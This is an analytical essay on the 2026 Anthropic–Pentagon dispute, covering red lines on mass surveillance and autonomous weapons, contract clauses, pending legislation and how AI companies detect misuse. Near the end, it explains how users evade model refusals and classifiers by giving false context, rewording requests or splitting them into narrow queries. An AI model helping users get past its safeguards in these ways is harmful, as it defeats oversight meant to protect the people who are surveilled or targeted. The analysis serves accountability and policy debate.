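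A commander might send a drone to patrol a stretch of sea for two hours and attack any warship of a particular enemy class, without anyone approving the individual target. The mission might well satisfy the directive if the drone has passed realistic tests and the commander understands its weaknesses and has good reason to think that no civilian ships are nearby. Under its red line, Anthropic would still refuse to let Claude run the drone, because no human takes part in selecting and engaging the ship.

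Senior officials normally have to review an autonomous weapon twice, once before formal development and again before the armed forces field it. Breaking Defense reported that the directive's 2023 revision allows the deputy secretary to waive either review "in cases of urgent military need". The directive also exempts some weapons from these reviews, including supervised systems that defend staffed bases and crewed ships against sudden or overwhelming attacks by incoming weapons. Michael's example of a drone swarm attacking a base while people there are asleep is close to this exemption, so a company that wanted to allow such defences but not other autonomous weapons could borrow the Pentagon's wording.

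Outsiders cannot easily judge how strict the reviews are. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reports that when a spokesman was asked that year which weapons had gone through them, he said the department could not comment on any particular system.

A statute would be much harder to change than the directive, because changing it requires a bill passed by both houses of Congress and either the president's signature or a veto override. Congress has required the Pentagon to notify it of changes to Directive 3000.09, but this requirement doesn't prevent them. In a memorandum on 5 June 2026, President Trump ordered the directive to be updated by 3 September and reviewed every year after that, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. Anyone who relies on the directive therefore needs to know which version is in force.

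A week after the memorandum, Senator Ruben Gallego wrote to Hegseth about the danger of rewriting the directive too quickly. He asked how the Pentagon would protect troops and allies if the new version sped up fielding, shortened testing or reduced commanders' ability to exercise judgment (Gallego, 2026). The Pentagon could tighten the directive just as easily. CSIS, a Washington think tank, wants the definition of an autonomous weapon to cover the software that selects targets as well as the drone or missile that strikes them, which could bring more systems under review.

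The law of armed conflict applies whatever the directive contains. Attackers must distinguish civilians from combatants and must not cause civilian harm that is excessive compared with the military advantage they expect. These rules forbid many possible uses of an unreliable weapon. Governments have argued for years about whether these rules also require a human to approve each target.

### Reliability and human involvement

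Amodei told Michael that Claude could not reliably conduct lethal autonomous warfare, given how serious a mistake could be. He wrote in January 2026 that the proposed limits came from Anthropic's "understanding of how these particular models behave" and were not an attempt to second-guess how the Pentagon runs its operations. Anthropic said that its training and testing supported his assessment of Claude, but the court's account of the emails includes no error rates, so outsiders cannot fully verify the claim.

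Experience with other military AI makes the claim plausible. In early tests, the Maven Smart System correctly identified tanks 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts, according to Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026). In snow, its accuracy fell to 30%. That was an early version of a different kind of AI, so the figures are little evidence of how often Claude would be wrong. But they show how quickly a system can get worse when the weather or terrain differs from its training data, so strong results elsewhere are a poor basis for assuming it will be reliable on the battlefield.

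The Pentagon's reply on weapons resembled its reply on surveillance. Parnell said it did not want autonomous weapons that "operate without human involvement". Another department statement, in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, said Directive 3000.09 maintains that a human operator "has always been in the loop". "In the loop" normally means that a human approves each attack, which the directive does not require. It sets out how the Pentagon can approve weapons that choose their own targets. "Human involvement" is even vaguer. A commander who sends a drone on patrol is involved, so the Pentagon could keep Parnell's promise and still use a weapon that Anthropic's red line excludes.

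Anthropic's own limit also leaves a large gap, because it does not cover AI that recommends targets for a person to approve. In a sworn declaration from June 2026, quoted by Just Security, the Pentagon's chief AI officer stated that Grok had contributed to work in Maven that helped US forces attack 2,000 targets in four days of the war with Iran, an average of about one every three minutes. Many people were presumably checking targets at once, so each may have had much longer than three minutes. But if they were too rushed to question the software's suggestions, their approval would have added little protection, and this use of AI would still not have crossed either of Anthropic's red lines.

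### People outside the United States

Anthropic's limit on surveillance protects Americans, and OpenAI's protects "U.S. persons and nationals". In US surveillance law, "US person" mainly means a citizen or permanent resident. Neither limit protects a German in Berlin, and they may not protect a German student in Boston, although the Fourth Amendment generally does while she is there.

US law has a similar gap. In *United States v. Verdugo-Urquidez* (1990), the Supreme Court held that the Fourth Amendment did not apply when American agents searched a Mexican citizen's homes in Mexico. Section 702 of FISA was written to let the government collect foreigners' messages. In 2022, President Biden ordered intelligence agencies to consider the privacy of people of every nationality when intercepting communications, but that was another executive order, which a later president could revoke.

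There are reasons to treat a government's own citizens differently from people abroad. A government that spies on its own people can use what it learns to punish opponents and stay in power, and it usually has much less power over people in other countries. Countries also need to gather intelligence on foreign armies and terrorists, and a company that refused all such work would be of little use to an intelligence agency.

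These are good reasons to allow foreign intelligence, but they don't justify mass surveillance of foreigners. The agency in the earlier example could buy the same kind of file on a million phones in Berlin, and almost everyone in it would be as innocent as the people in the American city. If mass surveillance violates fundamental rights, as Anthropic believes, it is hard to see why only Americans should have them. Anthropic's worry about unreliable models is even more serious abroad, because a faulty analysis of someone's movements in a war zone may lead to detention or an attack, according to Just Security. A company could meet much of this objection by refusing indiscriminate surveillance everywhere while still allowing agencies to investigate particular foreign targets. That limit would be broader than either company's current one, and the Pentagon would probably resist it more.

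### Bills that would turn the limits into law

Congress's defence act for the 2026 fiscal year contained nearly two dozen provisions on military AI, according to LawAI, an AI law research group. But many of them were meant to speed up adoption, and others directed the Pentagon to write its own standards. In 2026, after the dispute with Anthropic, several senators proposed firmer limits.

Senator Elissa Slotkin, a Democrat and former CIA analyst, introduced the AI Guardrails Act on 17 March. It would stop the Pentagon from using AI to spy on Americans, to launch nuclear weapons, or to kill with autonomous weapons unless a human authorises it, according to the Office of Senator Elissa Slotkin's *Slotkin Legislation Puts Common-sense Guardrails on DOD AI Use Around Lethal Force* (2026). The ban on domestic monitoring has an exception for cases with an individual legal basis, according to Congress.wiki's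 *AI Guardrails Act of 2026*. The ban would still prevent the bulk profiling in the example, because the agency has no particular reason to suspect most of the million owners. The secretary could personally sign a waiver for weapons. Just Security notes that the bill also calls for evidence that a system's error rate is no higher than a trained human operator's, a standard the early version of Maven would have failed.

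Slotkin's bill was still in committee at the end of August, according to Modern Action's *AI Guardrails Act of 2026*. Other Democrats introduced bills in June. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's bill would restrict domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons but, according to Responsible Statecraft, would exempt systems used for "so-called defensive purposes". Senator Adam Schiff's bill would require tests in realistic surroundings with civilians present.

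The proposal that got furthest came from Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed. Small Wars Journal reported that the Republican-majority Senate Armed Services Committee put most of it into its draft of the annual defence bill in June and sent the bill to the full Senate by 18 votes to 9. The draft would write into statute the directive's review process and its requirement for "appropriate levels of human judgment". Operators would have to be able to supervise and stop a weapon, and the Pentagon would have to keep records of how it selected targets. If the draft became law, Hegseth could no longer remove these requirements by rewriting the directive.

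Even so, the committee's text would not enact Anthropic's red line on weapons. The Arms Control Association says the text largely endorses the Pentagon's embrace of lethal autonomous weapons, and the draft urges the department to "maximize uses" of the technology. The patrolling drone might still be legal. On surveillance, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026), the draft would ban using AI to monitor, track, profile or target individuals in the United States. That would help the German student in Boston, whom a limit based on citizenship or residence might not cover. But the Arms Control Association considers the draft less specific on domestic surveillance than the rival Democratic bills, and less specific wording would leave the Pentagon's lawyers more room to decide what counts as profiling.

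The House version would instead require guidelines for AI that supports or recommends decisions about the use of force, including the choice of targets, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. These guidelines would address systems like Maven, which the companies' red lines on autonomy mostly don't cover, but the Pentagon would write the guidelines itself.

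By mid-October, the full House had passed its version of the defence bill, but the Senate's had passed only in committee (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*). A new text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), was still an unnumbered bill on 8 December. The Senate committee's limits will bind the Pentagon only if both chambers pass them and the president signs the bill. Until then, a company that wants either limit has to get it into a contract.

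## Writing the limits into a government contract

A company's red line binds a government customer only through the wording of their agreement, and a single word can decide whether it forbids anything new. The clause "no domestic surveillance" rules out even surveillance that the law allows, but "no unlawful domestic surveillance" only repeats a duty the government already had. Even the stronger wording can fail if the government alone decides what counts as surveillance, or if the company's only remedy comes after an agency has compiled its files. The effect of a clause that refers to the law also depends on whether it means the law on the day of signing or the law as officials later change it.

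### The order to permit any lawful use

Hegseth's memorandum of 9 January 2026 instructed his own officials and placed no duty on Anthropic or any other company until that company signed a contract containing the new language. The 180-day deadline fell on 8 July. The order covered every contract through which the department buys AI services, broad enough to include contracts with firms such as Palantir that supply another company's model.

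The order appears under a heading about replacing "Utopian Idealism" with "Hard-Nosed Realism". In the same paragraph of the Department of War memorandum, Hegseth rejected models with ideological "tuning" and called for "models free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". Tillipman thinks this can reasonably be read as covering technical limits as well as contractual ones. On that reading, a company that accepted an any-lawful-use clause but trained its model to refuse some lawful requests would still be selling a model the Pentagon did not want.

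Hegseth did not define "lawful" or say who would settle disagreements about it. In practice, the department's own lawyers decide first. If they conclude that an agency may analyse purchased data, the analysis can go ahead under an any-lawful-use clause even if no court has considered the question. The company can dispute the lawyers' conclusion, but it needs a forum for doing so and enough information to know that it should.

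In the same memorandum, Hegseth created a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" with the power to waive requirements that do not come from a statute, and he listed testing and certification among the areas where officials should remove obstacles. Directive 3000.09 does not come from a statute, but Hegseth did not mention it and it has its own waiver procedure, so the board may have no power over it. Even so, a company whose contract forbids only what Pentagon policy forbids depends on rules that the Pentagon was looking for faster ways to set aside.

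The memorandum left some room for bargaining. Seven weeks later, the Pentagon signed an agreement with OpenAI that permits use for all lawful purposes but lists several restrictions.

### Anthropic's restrictions and the failed revision

Anthropic's approach was to exclude particular uses whether or not the law allowed them. The full terms of its Pentagon contracts are not public, but Amodei says they never included the two disputed uses. Drawing on public and private sources, the blogger thezvi reports in *A Tale of Three Contracts* that the 2025 contract expressly prohibited mass domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons without a human in the "kill chain", the steps from finding a target to striking it. He also reports that the contract did not include a clause permitting all lawful uses.

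Leaving a use out of a contract is legally different from prohibiting it. If a contract only lists approved uses and surveillance isn't among them, a later clause permitting "all lawful uses" would add it. An express prohibition is more likely to survive such a clause, because courts usually give specific terms priority over general ones. Anthropic therefore had good reason to insist on explicit bans in its next agreement, even if the old one had never caused trouble.

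An absolute ban also avoids disputes about which version of the law applies, but the parties can still dispute the ban's wording. No statute defines "mass domestic surveillance", so it is unclear how many people an agency would have to profile before the surveillance became "mass". Tillipman writes that Anthropic reportedly wanted to keep the power to enforce its limits. That power would have made the bans much stronger, but it would also have let the company act on its own reading of a vague phrase. The Pentagon's complaint about a private veto is strongest on this point.

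During the attempt to revise the contract, the Pentagon offered to affirm that it would ensure "appropriate human oversight" and "retain the ability to override or disable the AI system", followed by the words "as appropriate", according to Emil Michael, as thezvi quotes him. Anthropic's lawyers saw those last two words as a loophole. If the Pentagon decided that a weapon should have no override because an enemy might use it, which could be a sensible military decision, the clause would not require one.

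According to thezvi, the two sides had probably found acceptable wording on weapons by the end but still disagreed about data. Anthropic offered to allow work under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, as long as Claude did not have to analyse large amounts of third-party and public data about Americans. The Pentagon was willing to drop most uses of "as appropriate" but insisted on the data analysis. If this is right, the last obstacle resembled the example of the one million phones, and Parnell's assurance that the Pentagon had "no interest" in mass surveillance must have rested on a narrow definition of the term.

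I would not put too much weight on this account, because the author openly sides with Anthropic and warns that his private sources could be mistaken or lying. But it fits what happened next, because purchased data was also the gap that OpenAI had to close within days of signing.

### OpenAI's published terms

OpenAI published extracts from its agreement on 28 February 2026, the day after signing. The extracts begin with permission for "all lawful purposes", subject to the law, operational needs and "well-established safety and oversight protocols". The restrictions come afterwards, and most depend on existing rules.

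The clause on weapons, for example, is narrower than OpenAI's announced red line, which is that nobody may use its technology to direct autonomous weapons. The contract states that the system will not independently direct them "in any case where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". The clause therefore applies only where another rule already requires human control. That may not be often, because Directive 3000.09 requires human judgment, which need not mean manual control. A Pentagon lawyer could argue that no rule requires human control of the patrolling drone described earlier, so the contract does not forbid it.

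OpenAI replies that its models run only in the cloud, whereas a fully autonomous weapon would need a model on the weapon itself. That argument is about technical safeguards, and its strength doesn't depend on the contract's weapons clause. The restriction on other high-stakes decisions has the same structure as the one on weapons, covering decisions that already require a human's approval "under the same authorities".

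The original surveillance clause was weaker still. It required the Pentagon to handle private information in line with the Fourth Amendment and other existing law, and it banned "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information "as consistent with these authorities". Almost any programme has some constraints, so this ban excludes very little. The extract also barred use for domestic law enforcement except as permitted by law, including the Posse Comitatus Act, an 1878 statute that restricts the use of the armed forces as police.

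The public reaction was hostile. Hundreds of OpenAI and Google employees signed a letter supporting Anthropic's position, and some users boycotted ChatGPT. On 2 March, OpenAI announced two more sentences for the contract. The first begins "consistent with applicable laws" and bars the Pentagon from "intentionally" using the system for domestic surveillance of Americans. In the second, the Pentagon "understands" this to prohibit deliberate tracking, surveillance or monitoring, "including through the procurement or use of commercially acquired personal or identifiable information".

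The new language was a real improvement because it deals directly with purchased data, which the first version did not mention, and is not limited to "mass" surveillance. Tillipman nevertheless finds two weaknesses. The first is the opening phrase, "consistent with applicable laws", which could simply reinforce the ban or could mean that it bans only what the law already prohibits. She favours the second reading because the rest of the agreement also defines its limits by existing authorities, which the Pentagon interprets.

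Her other concern is the word "intentionally". Imagine that an officer asks the model to map a foreign suspect's contacts, and the answer includes detailed profiles of 40 Americans. The officer can say the foreigner was the target and the profiles were incidental. Whether the Pentagon has broken the agreement then depends on how the officer described the task, though the 40 people lose the same privacy either way. Tillipman suggests that a contract could define domestic surveillance to include outputs like these when they are foreseeable, or require a set procedure whenever the model produces them.

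OpenAI and its critics also disagree about whether later changes in the law would affect the contract's limits. OpenAI maintains that the contract refers to surveillance and weapons rules "as they exist today", so the Pentagon could not loosen the limits by rewriting its policies. The published wording supports this only for the weapons rule, Directive 3000.09, which it cites with its date, 25 January 2023. It cites the surveillance laws without dates, and the word "applicable" would normally mean whatever law applies when the Pentagon uses the system. According to thezvi, nearly all the legal opinions he had seen rejected OpenAI's interpretation, although he thought there was a case for it on the directive.

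This matters in practice because President Trump ordered an update to the directive in June. If a new version dropped the requirement for realistic testing, OpenAI could argue that its contract still imposed the 2023 requirement. But the ban on directing weapons, in the same paragraph of the contract, refers to "Department policy" without a date, so a new policy that required less human control could narrow the ban. A company could avoid this problem by attaching the current rules to the contract and adding that later changes cannot loosen the contract's limits. OpenAI may have done this in a part it hasn't published. If so, publishing that part would settle much of the argument.

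### Who decides, and what happens after a breach

Tillipman argues that the main difference between the two companies' approaches is who interprets the limits. Anthropic wanted prohibitions that it could enforce, while OpenAI accepted limits that the government interprets, at least in the first instance. She thinks the Pentagon could accept OpenAI's terms because they removed the risk that a supplier would disable the system during an operation. Altman seemed to confirm this division of power when he told OpenAI's staff, "You do not get to make operational decisions."

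OpenAI says it "could terminate" the contract if the government violated the terms, though it does not expect a violation. Termination would come too late for anyone the Pentagon had already profiled. OpenAI may also hesitate to terminate, because it would have to withdraw its models from work it supports in order to stop one use it opposes. A right to suspend only the disputed use, followed by a quick decision from a security-cleared arbitrator, would be more useful. The Pentagon would probably resist even that, because the suspended use might be part of an operation.

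An AI company may not be able to terminate its contract in wartime. Tillipman cites a *Washington Post* report that if Anthropic told the armed forces to stop using Claude, the administration would use "government powers" to keep the technology until it had a replacement. OpenAI has described no remedy other than termination. The Pentagon planned a working group of AI companies, cloud providers and its own officials to discuss privacy and new capabilities, but the group would have no power to order anyone to stop.

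The terms also conflict over technical safeguards. OpenAI says it has full discretion over them, but the Pentagon may use the system for all lawful purposes. If a safeguard blocks a lawful request, the published extracts do not establish which provision prevails. OpenAI could argue that its safeguards are among the "well-established safety and oversight protocols" that qualify the permission. The Pentagon could answer that the phrase means its own protocols, and that the safeguards were supposed to catch unlawful uses. The contract may resolve this elsewhere, but none of the extracts contains the discretion OpenAI claims.

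OpenAI also claimed that its agreement had more guardrails than any earlier one for classified work, "including Anthropic's". According to thezvi, OpenAI believed antitrust law prevented it from consulting Anthropic about terms, so the two companies never compared their contracts and OpenAI was poorly placed to judge. On the published wording, Anthropic's reported bans are stronger on autonomous weapons because they don't depend on other rules. OpenAI's amended clause may be broader on surveillance, since it omits the word "mass". OpenAI's claim to have the better agreement depends mostly on its safeguards.

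### What the released contracts reveal

In September 2026, The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* described more than 400 pages of original contract documents. The news site obtained them by suing under the Freedom of Information Act, which gives the public a right to request federal records. They cover the July 2025 agreements with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, and later amendments. Many of the pages are heavily redacted.

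The four companies agreed to much of the same language. Each would build prototypes to "improve military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making". They would also advise the Pentagon on its AI strategy, predict risks from future models and take part in simulated exercises. In return, they could receive sensitive information, including mission briefings meant to help them develop and apply their technology. Those general briefings would not entitle a company to learn how officers had used its model, which it would need to know to discover a breach.

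All four agreements also anticipate refining models for "intelligence analysis, cybersecurity, and autonomous systems". Sophia Goodfriend, a research fellow at the University of Cambridge, told The Intercept that this casts doubt on the companies' supposed limits, because they announced red lines on autonomous weapons long after agreeing to work on autonomous systems. She is right that the companies were more involved in military work than their public statements suggested. But an autonomous system could also be a drone that delivers supplies or a program that finds faults in a network, and neither would cross Anthropic's red line on weapons that choose their own targets. The phrase is still a reason to ask what Anthropic was building, but the redactions make that hard to determine.

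The most relevant document is an amendment to OpenAI's contract, dated 27 February 2026, that covers classified networks. It provides for OpenAI engineers to work alongside government staff, including in "warfighting support settings" such as combatant commands, the headquarters that run US military operations. The government redacted the entire "System Oversight" section, which might explain who controls the safeguards and who investigates suspected violations.

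Officials also blacked out the text of a section on testing and refining OpenAI's "Mission Models". The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* reports that an earlier version of that section called for "minimal refusal rates", although OpenAI and the Pentagon say that version was a draft that never took effect.

The document also predates the amendment of 2 March, so it can't confirm the new language on purchased data. Outsiders have only OpenAI's own publication of that language and its spokesman's later statement that the signed agreement reflects the company's red lines. OpenAI is unlikely to have invented contract terms that the Pentagon could publicly deny, so the greater risk is that some other section qualifies them.

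The government cited military secrecy and corporate confidentiality to justify redacting what the companies would deliver. Those are reasonable grounds for hiding a list of classified projects, but much weaker grounds for hiding a limit on surveillance of Americans, because such a limit reveals little about any operation. OpenAI has already published several such limits without any obvious harm to national security.

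The February amendment suggests that OpenAI expanded its July 2025 prototype deal instead of signing a new standard procurement contract. Prototype deals are often other transaction agreements, as Anthropic's was, so OpenAI's probably is too. If so, OpenAI cannot count on the usual disputes statute, and the redacted pages matter even more.

Google and xAI also reached follow-up agreements to put their models on classified networks. Google reached its agreement in April 2026. The Intercept was still waiting for the government to release both agreements when it published its findings. The Google and xAI documents it did have contain no section on system oversight, but the classified agreements could still include one. Google's earlier contract provides for seminars on "responsible AI", which may improve officers' judgment but do not forbid anything.

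Altman predicted that at least one competitor, which he assumed would be xAI, would effectively tell the Pentagon, "We'll do whatever you want." That is a rival's guess and should not count as evidence of what xAI signed. The Pentagon's May 2026 announcement of a larger group of companies shows that each has a deal, but it doesn't reliably show whether any of them asked for restrictions.

### The purchased phone records under each agreement

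The earlier example of one million phones is a useful test of these texts. Suppose the agency plans to identify the owners and map their contacts, its lawyers consider the plan lawful, and no court has ruled otherwise.

| Terms | Could the agency use the model? | What the answer depends on |
|---|---|---|
| An any-lawful-use clause with no exceptions | Yes | The agency's lawyers decide a disputed legal question in its favour |
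| Anthropic's restrictions | No | The ban applies even to lawful surveillance, and a whole city is "mass" on any sensible reading |
| OpenAI's terms of February 2026 | Probably | The lawyers can treat data on sale as not "private", and point to internal rules as constraints |
| OpenAI's terms as amended in March | Probably not | The clause names purchased data, but the Pentagon interprets it first |
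| Google's and xAI's classified agreements | No reliable answer | The government had not released the full texts by September 2026 |

The amended OpenAI terms are the hardest case. In comments that thezvi reproduces, Brad Carson, a former general counsel of the US Army, imagined himself as an "evil" Pentagon lawyer trying to get around them. He would start by arguing that "surveillance" has a technical meaning in the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which the clause mentions. Analysing records that the government has bought would fall outside that meaning, so a ban on surveillance would not cover it.

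Carson would have more trouble with the words "tracking" and "monitoring", because neither has the same technical history. He would argue that both imply following somebody over time, so an analyst who runs a single search, with no target, for phones that were near a particular street in Tulsa on 2 March is doing neither. He would also point out that the Pentagon only "understands" the limitation to prohibit these things, which might be weaker than saying that the contract prohibits them.

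Carson's first argument seems to me the weakest. The second sentence of the amendment applies the limit to surveillance "including through" purchased data. If surveillance could never involve purchased data, those words would have no purpose, and courts generally avoid interpretations that make part of a contract meaningless. His argument about single searches is better, but it would not help the agency in this example, because following a million phones for 30 days is tracking in any ordinary sense. But the agency could get much of what it wanted by asking a thousand narrow questions, each looking like a single search.

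The reading of the clause most favourable to OpenAI is also open to doubt. Read literally, the clause would stop the Pentagon from using the model to monitor even one American whom a court had allowed it to watch as a suspected foreign spy, which the Pentagon is unlikely to have intended. The Pentagon can plausibly argue that "consistent with applicable laws" preserves monitoring the law permits. If that argument succeeds for one suspect, it is harder to stop it from covering a lawful purchase of a million people's records. A more careful clause would ban bulk analysis of purchased data about Americans outright and make a separate exception for individual court orders.

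Carson called the new language an improvement if both sides act in good faith, because it adds a restriction that current law lacks. His exercise shows how well the clause might hold up against an official who wanted to get around it.

OpenAI also reports that the Pentagon affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would not use OpenAI's services without a new agreement. This would rule out the example agency's project without relying on a definition of surveillance. But the affirmation is not in the new contract language that OpenAI quoted, so it may be a separate assurance. It also may not cover intelligence staff who work elsewhere in the department, for example at a combatant command.

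### The civilian clause and the vendor's own terms

Civilian agencies buy much of their technology through contracts that the General Services Administration (GSA) negotiates for the whole government. In 2026, GSA wrote a standard clause for large language models, GSAR 552.239-7001, which took effect on 19 October. According to the law firm Alston & Bird, GSA intended it for its main government-wide contracts, including the Federal Supply Schedule, a catalogue of pre-negotiated deals. Most of the clause is about protecting government data, but its first draft would also have ended most red lines in civilian contracts.

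That draft, GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), came out in March, a week after the break with Anthropic. It would give the government a licence to use an AI system "for any lawful Government purpose". Baker Botts' *GSA's New AI Clause* points out that under the draft, a system also "must not refuse to produce data outputs or conduct analyses" because of the supplier's discretionary policies. If the supplier's terms conflicted with the clause, the clause would take precedence.

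Together, these provisions went further than the terms OpenAI published. They would have overridden a company's usage policy and prohibited the refusals the company trains into its model to support that policy. If a civilian agency had bought the same phone records and asked Claude to profile the city, Anthropic could not have relied on its terms of service, and it would have been in breach if Claude had refused on the basis of Anthropic's policy.

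GSA removed the lawful-use licence and the ban on refusals from its June draft, according to Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins (2026) in *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*. *GSA Seeks Comment on Updated AI Contract Clause* (2026), by the law firm Wiley, explains that the revision limited the government's licence to the purpose and scope of the contract. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) describes the changes GSA made between June and the final version and does not report that either provision returned, so the lawful-use right appears to have been dropped.

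Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* confirms that the clause still takes precedence over a supplier's conflicting policies, terms of service and other commercial agreements. It therefore overrides a company's red lines only where they conflict with it. A usage policy that lets the supplier train on government data might well conflict, but one that forbids domestic surveillance is much less likely to, now that the clause no longer promises the government every lawful use. Such a ban can probably still bind an agency if the contract includes it.

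An agency might look for a conflict elsewhere in the clause, which requires the supplier to use "reasonable efforts" to design and train its model to respond to requests for "factual information or analysis" and to prioritize accuracy and objectivity. An official could describe a profile of a million phone owners as factual analysis and complain when the model refuses to produce it. That would stretch the provision, which seems to be mainly about the quality of answers, and "reasonable efforts" is a modest standard. But in *‘Hallelujah’* (Will, 2026), Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology warned that an administration with a political agenda could interpret the wording broadly and try to force a supplier to comply.

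The government also reserved the right to test models for bias, safety and "unsolicited ideological content". Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, said she did not know exactly what the last phrase meant. The government might apply it to a company that cites human rights to explain a refusal.

The remedies in the final clause mostly favour the government. It can suspend its use of a model "at any time", whereas under the June draft a suspension would have lasted only until the supplier fixed the problem. A supplier must report its own material violations within 72 hours, and must report within seven days any significant change that weakens the model's safety guardrails or makes its performance materially worse. A company that adds a new refusal could find it hard to say whether the change makes the model safer or worse at its job.

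None of this actively protects a supplier with red lines. GSA stopped short of overriding such limits, but an agency can still ask for an any-lawful-use term in its own order, and Hegseth's memorandum still applies to the Pentagon's contracts. A supplier that wants to keep a limit has to get it into each agreement and defend it there. This matters for Anthropic, which sells Claude to federal agencies through GSA. Wilkinson (2026), in *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts*, reports that in October GSA secured a 40% discount on usage with no minimum purchase.

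The clause may also change. GSA issued it as a "class deviation", which lets the agency depart from its usual regulations before completing a formal rulemaking. Contracting officers may add the clause to existing contracts as well as new ones. GSA still plans a formal rulemaking and could use it to propose the lawful-use right again, but it would have to invite public comment first.

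## Enforcing the limits and detecting breaches

Even a well-written limit does little if the company can't tell whether its customer is following it. A company may be able to prevent a forbidden use without being able to detect one, or the reverse. For example, a model on a classified network may refuse a request without anyone at the company knowing, while a log can show a breach only after the user has the answer. Who runs the model largely determines which of these the company can do, and Anthropic and OpenAI made very different arrangements with the Pentagon.

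### What Anthropic can see of Claude Gov

Anthropic trains each Claude Gov model and delivers it to the Pentagon or a contractor. Cloud providers and Pentagon staff then test it with prompts that imitate real work, while Anthropic only responds to their feedback and requests. The model does not change once it is in service, and according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California, Anthropic cannot update it like ordinary software. To change how it behaves, Anthropic would have to train a replacement, which the Pentagon would have to test and approve.

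The commercial version of Claude also has safeguards that detect harmful activity in real time and can sometimes intervene. Claude Gov has only a limited monitor, which gives prompts risk scores but cannot block a request or affect the model's answer. Suppose an analyst asks Claude Gov to profile everyone who attended a protest. The model's training might lead it to refuse. If it complies, the monitor may record a high score, but Anthropic cannot read the scores, and the court did not say whether anyone in the government does.

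The court record contradicts early, more reassuring descriptions of Claude Gov. In March 2026, thezvi wrote that it had classifiers that could refuse requests and that Anthropic engineers helping with the system could monitor queries. The court record is better evidence on both points because it rests on a sworn declaration, which the government did not rebut despite its strong interest in showing that Anthropic had hidden access.

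The Pentagon was accusing Anthropic of being able to disable Claude during an operation, which gave the company a reason to stress how little it could do. Axios' *Anthropic* (2026) reports that the company told the Washington appeals court it had no visibility into deployed models and no "kill switch". That answered the accusation well, but it also means Anthropic can promise the public very little about how the Pentagon uses Claude.

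In February, a source told Axios that Anthropic was confident the military had always complied with its usage policy (*Pentagon's use of Claude during Maduro raid sparks Anthropic feud*, 2026). Anthropic can't have based that confidence on reading the military's prompts. Bloomberg News later asked Amodei whether the military had used Anthropic's tools in an airstrike that killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren. He did not know, according to The Intercept.

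### What OpenAI can see from the cloud

OpenAI has more control because it runs what it calls a "safety stack", which Fortune (2026) describes as a layered system of technical, policy and human controls between a model and its real-world use. The models run only in the cloud, so OpenAI can check requests as they arrive, partly with classifiers.

OpenAI can also update its classifiers without replacing the model, for example if its staff discover that users are evading a block by rewording their requests. Security-cleared engineers help the government use the system, and cleared safety researchers are also meant to be "in the loop". OpenAI says its arrangement will let it "independently verify that these red lines are not crossed".

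OpenAI made that claim before the details were settled. Four days later, on 4 March, its national security policy lead, Connie LaRossa, said the terms of the safeguards "are still being negotiated", according to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO attacks OpenAI's Pentagon deal as "safety theater"*. The two sides had set aside three months to work out the technical mechanisms and particular deployments. The government redacted the contract's section on system oversight, so outsiders don't know what the two sides agreed.

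A customer this large is also difficult for people to oversee. The Intercept's *OpenAI on Surveillance and Autonomous Killings* (2026) points out that the Pentagon has more than two million service members and nearly 800,000 civilian staff. If 100,000 of them each sent ten requests a day, that would be one million requests. A reviewer spending two minutes on each could read 240 in an eight-hour day, so reading them all would take more than 4,000 reviewers. In practice, people can read only a sample and whatever the classifiers flag.

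OpenAI's engineers may get a closer view of a project than any classifier provides, but mostly of the projects they are helping with, and an officer planning something forbidden has no reason to invite them. A cleared employee who does discover a breach generally can't describe classified details to uncleared colleagues, who may include the people deciding whether to end the contract. Before the deal, OpenAI wanted cleared researchers who could track how the Pentagon was using its technology, according to Axios' *Sam Altman says OpenAI shares Anthropic's red lines in Pentagon fight* (2026). It is unclear whether these researchers can see all of that use or only part.

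OpenAI's argument that cloud hosting rules out autonomous weapons works fairly well for drones, because a drone that needs a distant server becomes useless when an enemy jams its radio link. But a model in a data centre could still pick targets from satellite images and send the coordinates to missiles without anyone's approval. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic’s* notes that cloud networks could run automated decision-making systems, although these are easier to control or cut off. Anthropic reportedly thought the cloud restriction made no difference, because any use of these models for weapons would be in the cloud anyway.

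### The charge of "safety theater"

Hours after OpenAI announced its deal, Amodei wrote a memo to Anthropic's staff, which soon leaked. He estimated that safeguards like OpenAI's were "maybe 20% real and 80% safety theater" in military work. According to The Decoder, he argued that a model lacks information about whether a human is in the loop, whether the data it is analysing comes from Americans, or whether the people in the data agreed to its use. He added that users can often get past a refusal just by giving the model false information about the data.

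The earlier example of one million phones strongly supports this argument. The agency might ask the model to group phones by their overnight location and list those that are often in the same place at the same time. A city planner studying commuters or an analyst tracking a militia abroad could send nearly the same request. Amodei overstates the difficulty a little, since the coordinates would reveal that the phones were in an American city. But they would not reveal whether the agency bought the records or had a court order. An officer wanting to hide the city could also replace the coordinates with distances from an arbitrary point, and the model could still work out who met whom.

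| Safeguard | What it could stop or reveal | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals trained into the model | An openly forbidden request, on any network | The same request with a false explanation |
| Classifiers that OpenAI runs | Suspicious wording, or many similar requests | The purpose and legal basis of an ordinary-looking request |
| Cloud-only hosting | A model on board a drone or missile | A remote model that selects targets |
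| Cleared company staff | Misuse in projects they work on | Projects that nobody shows them |
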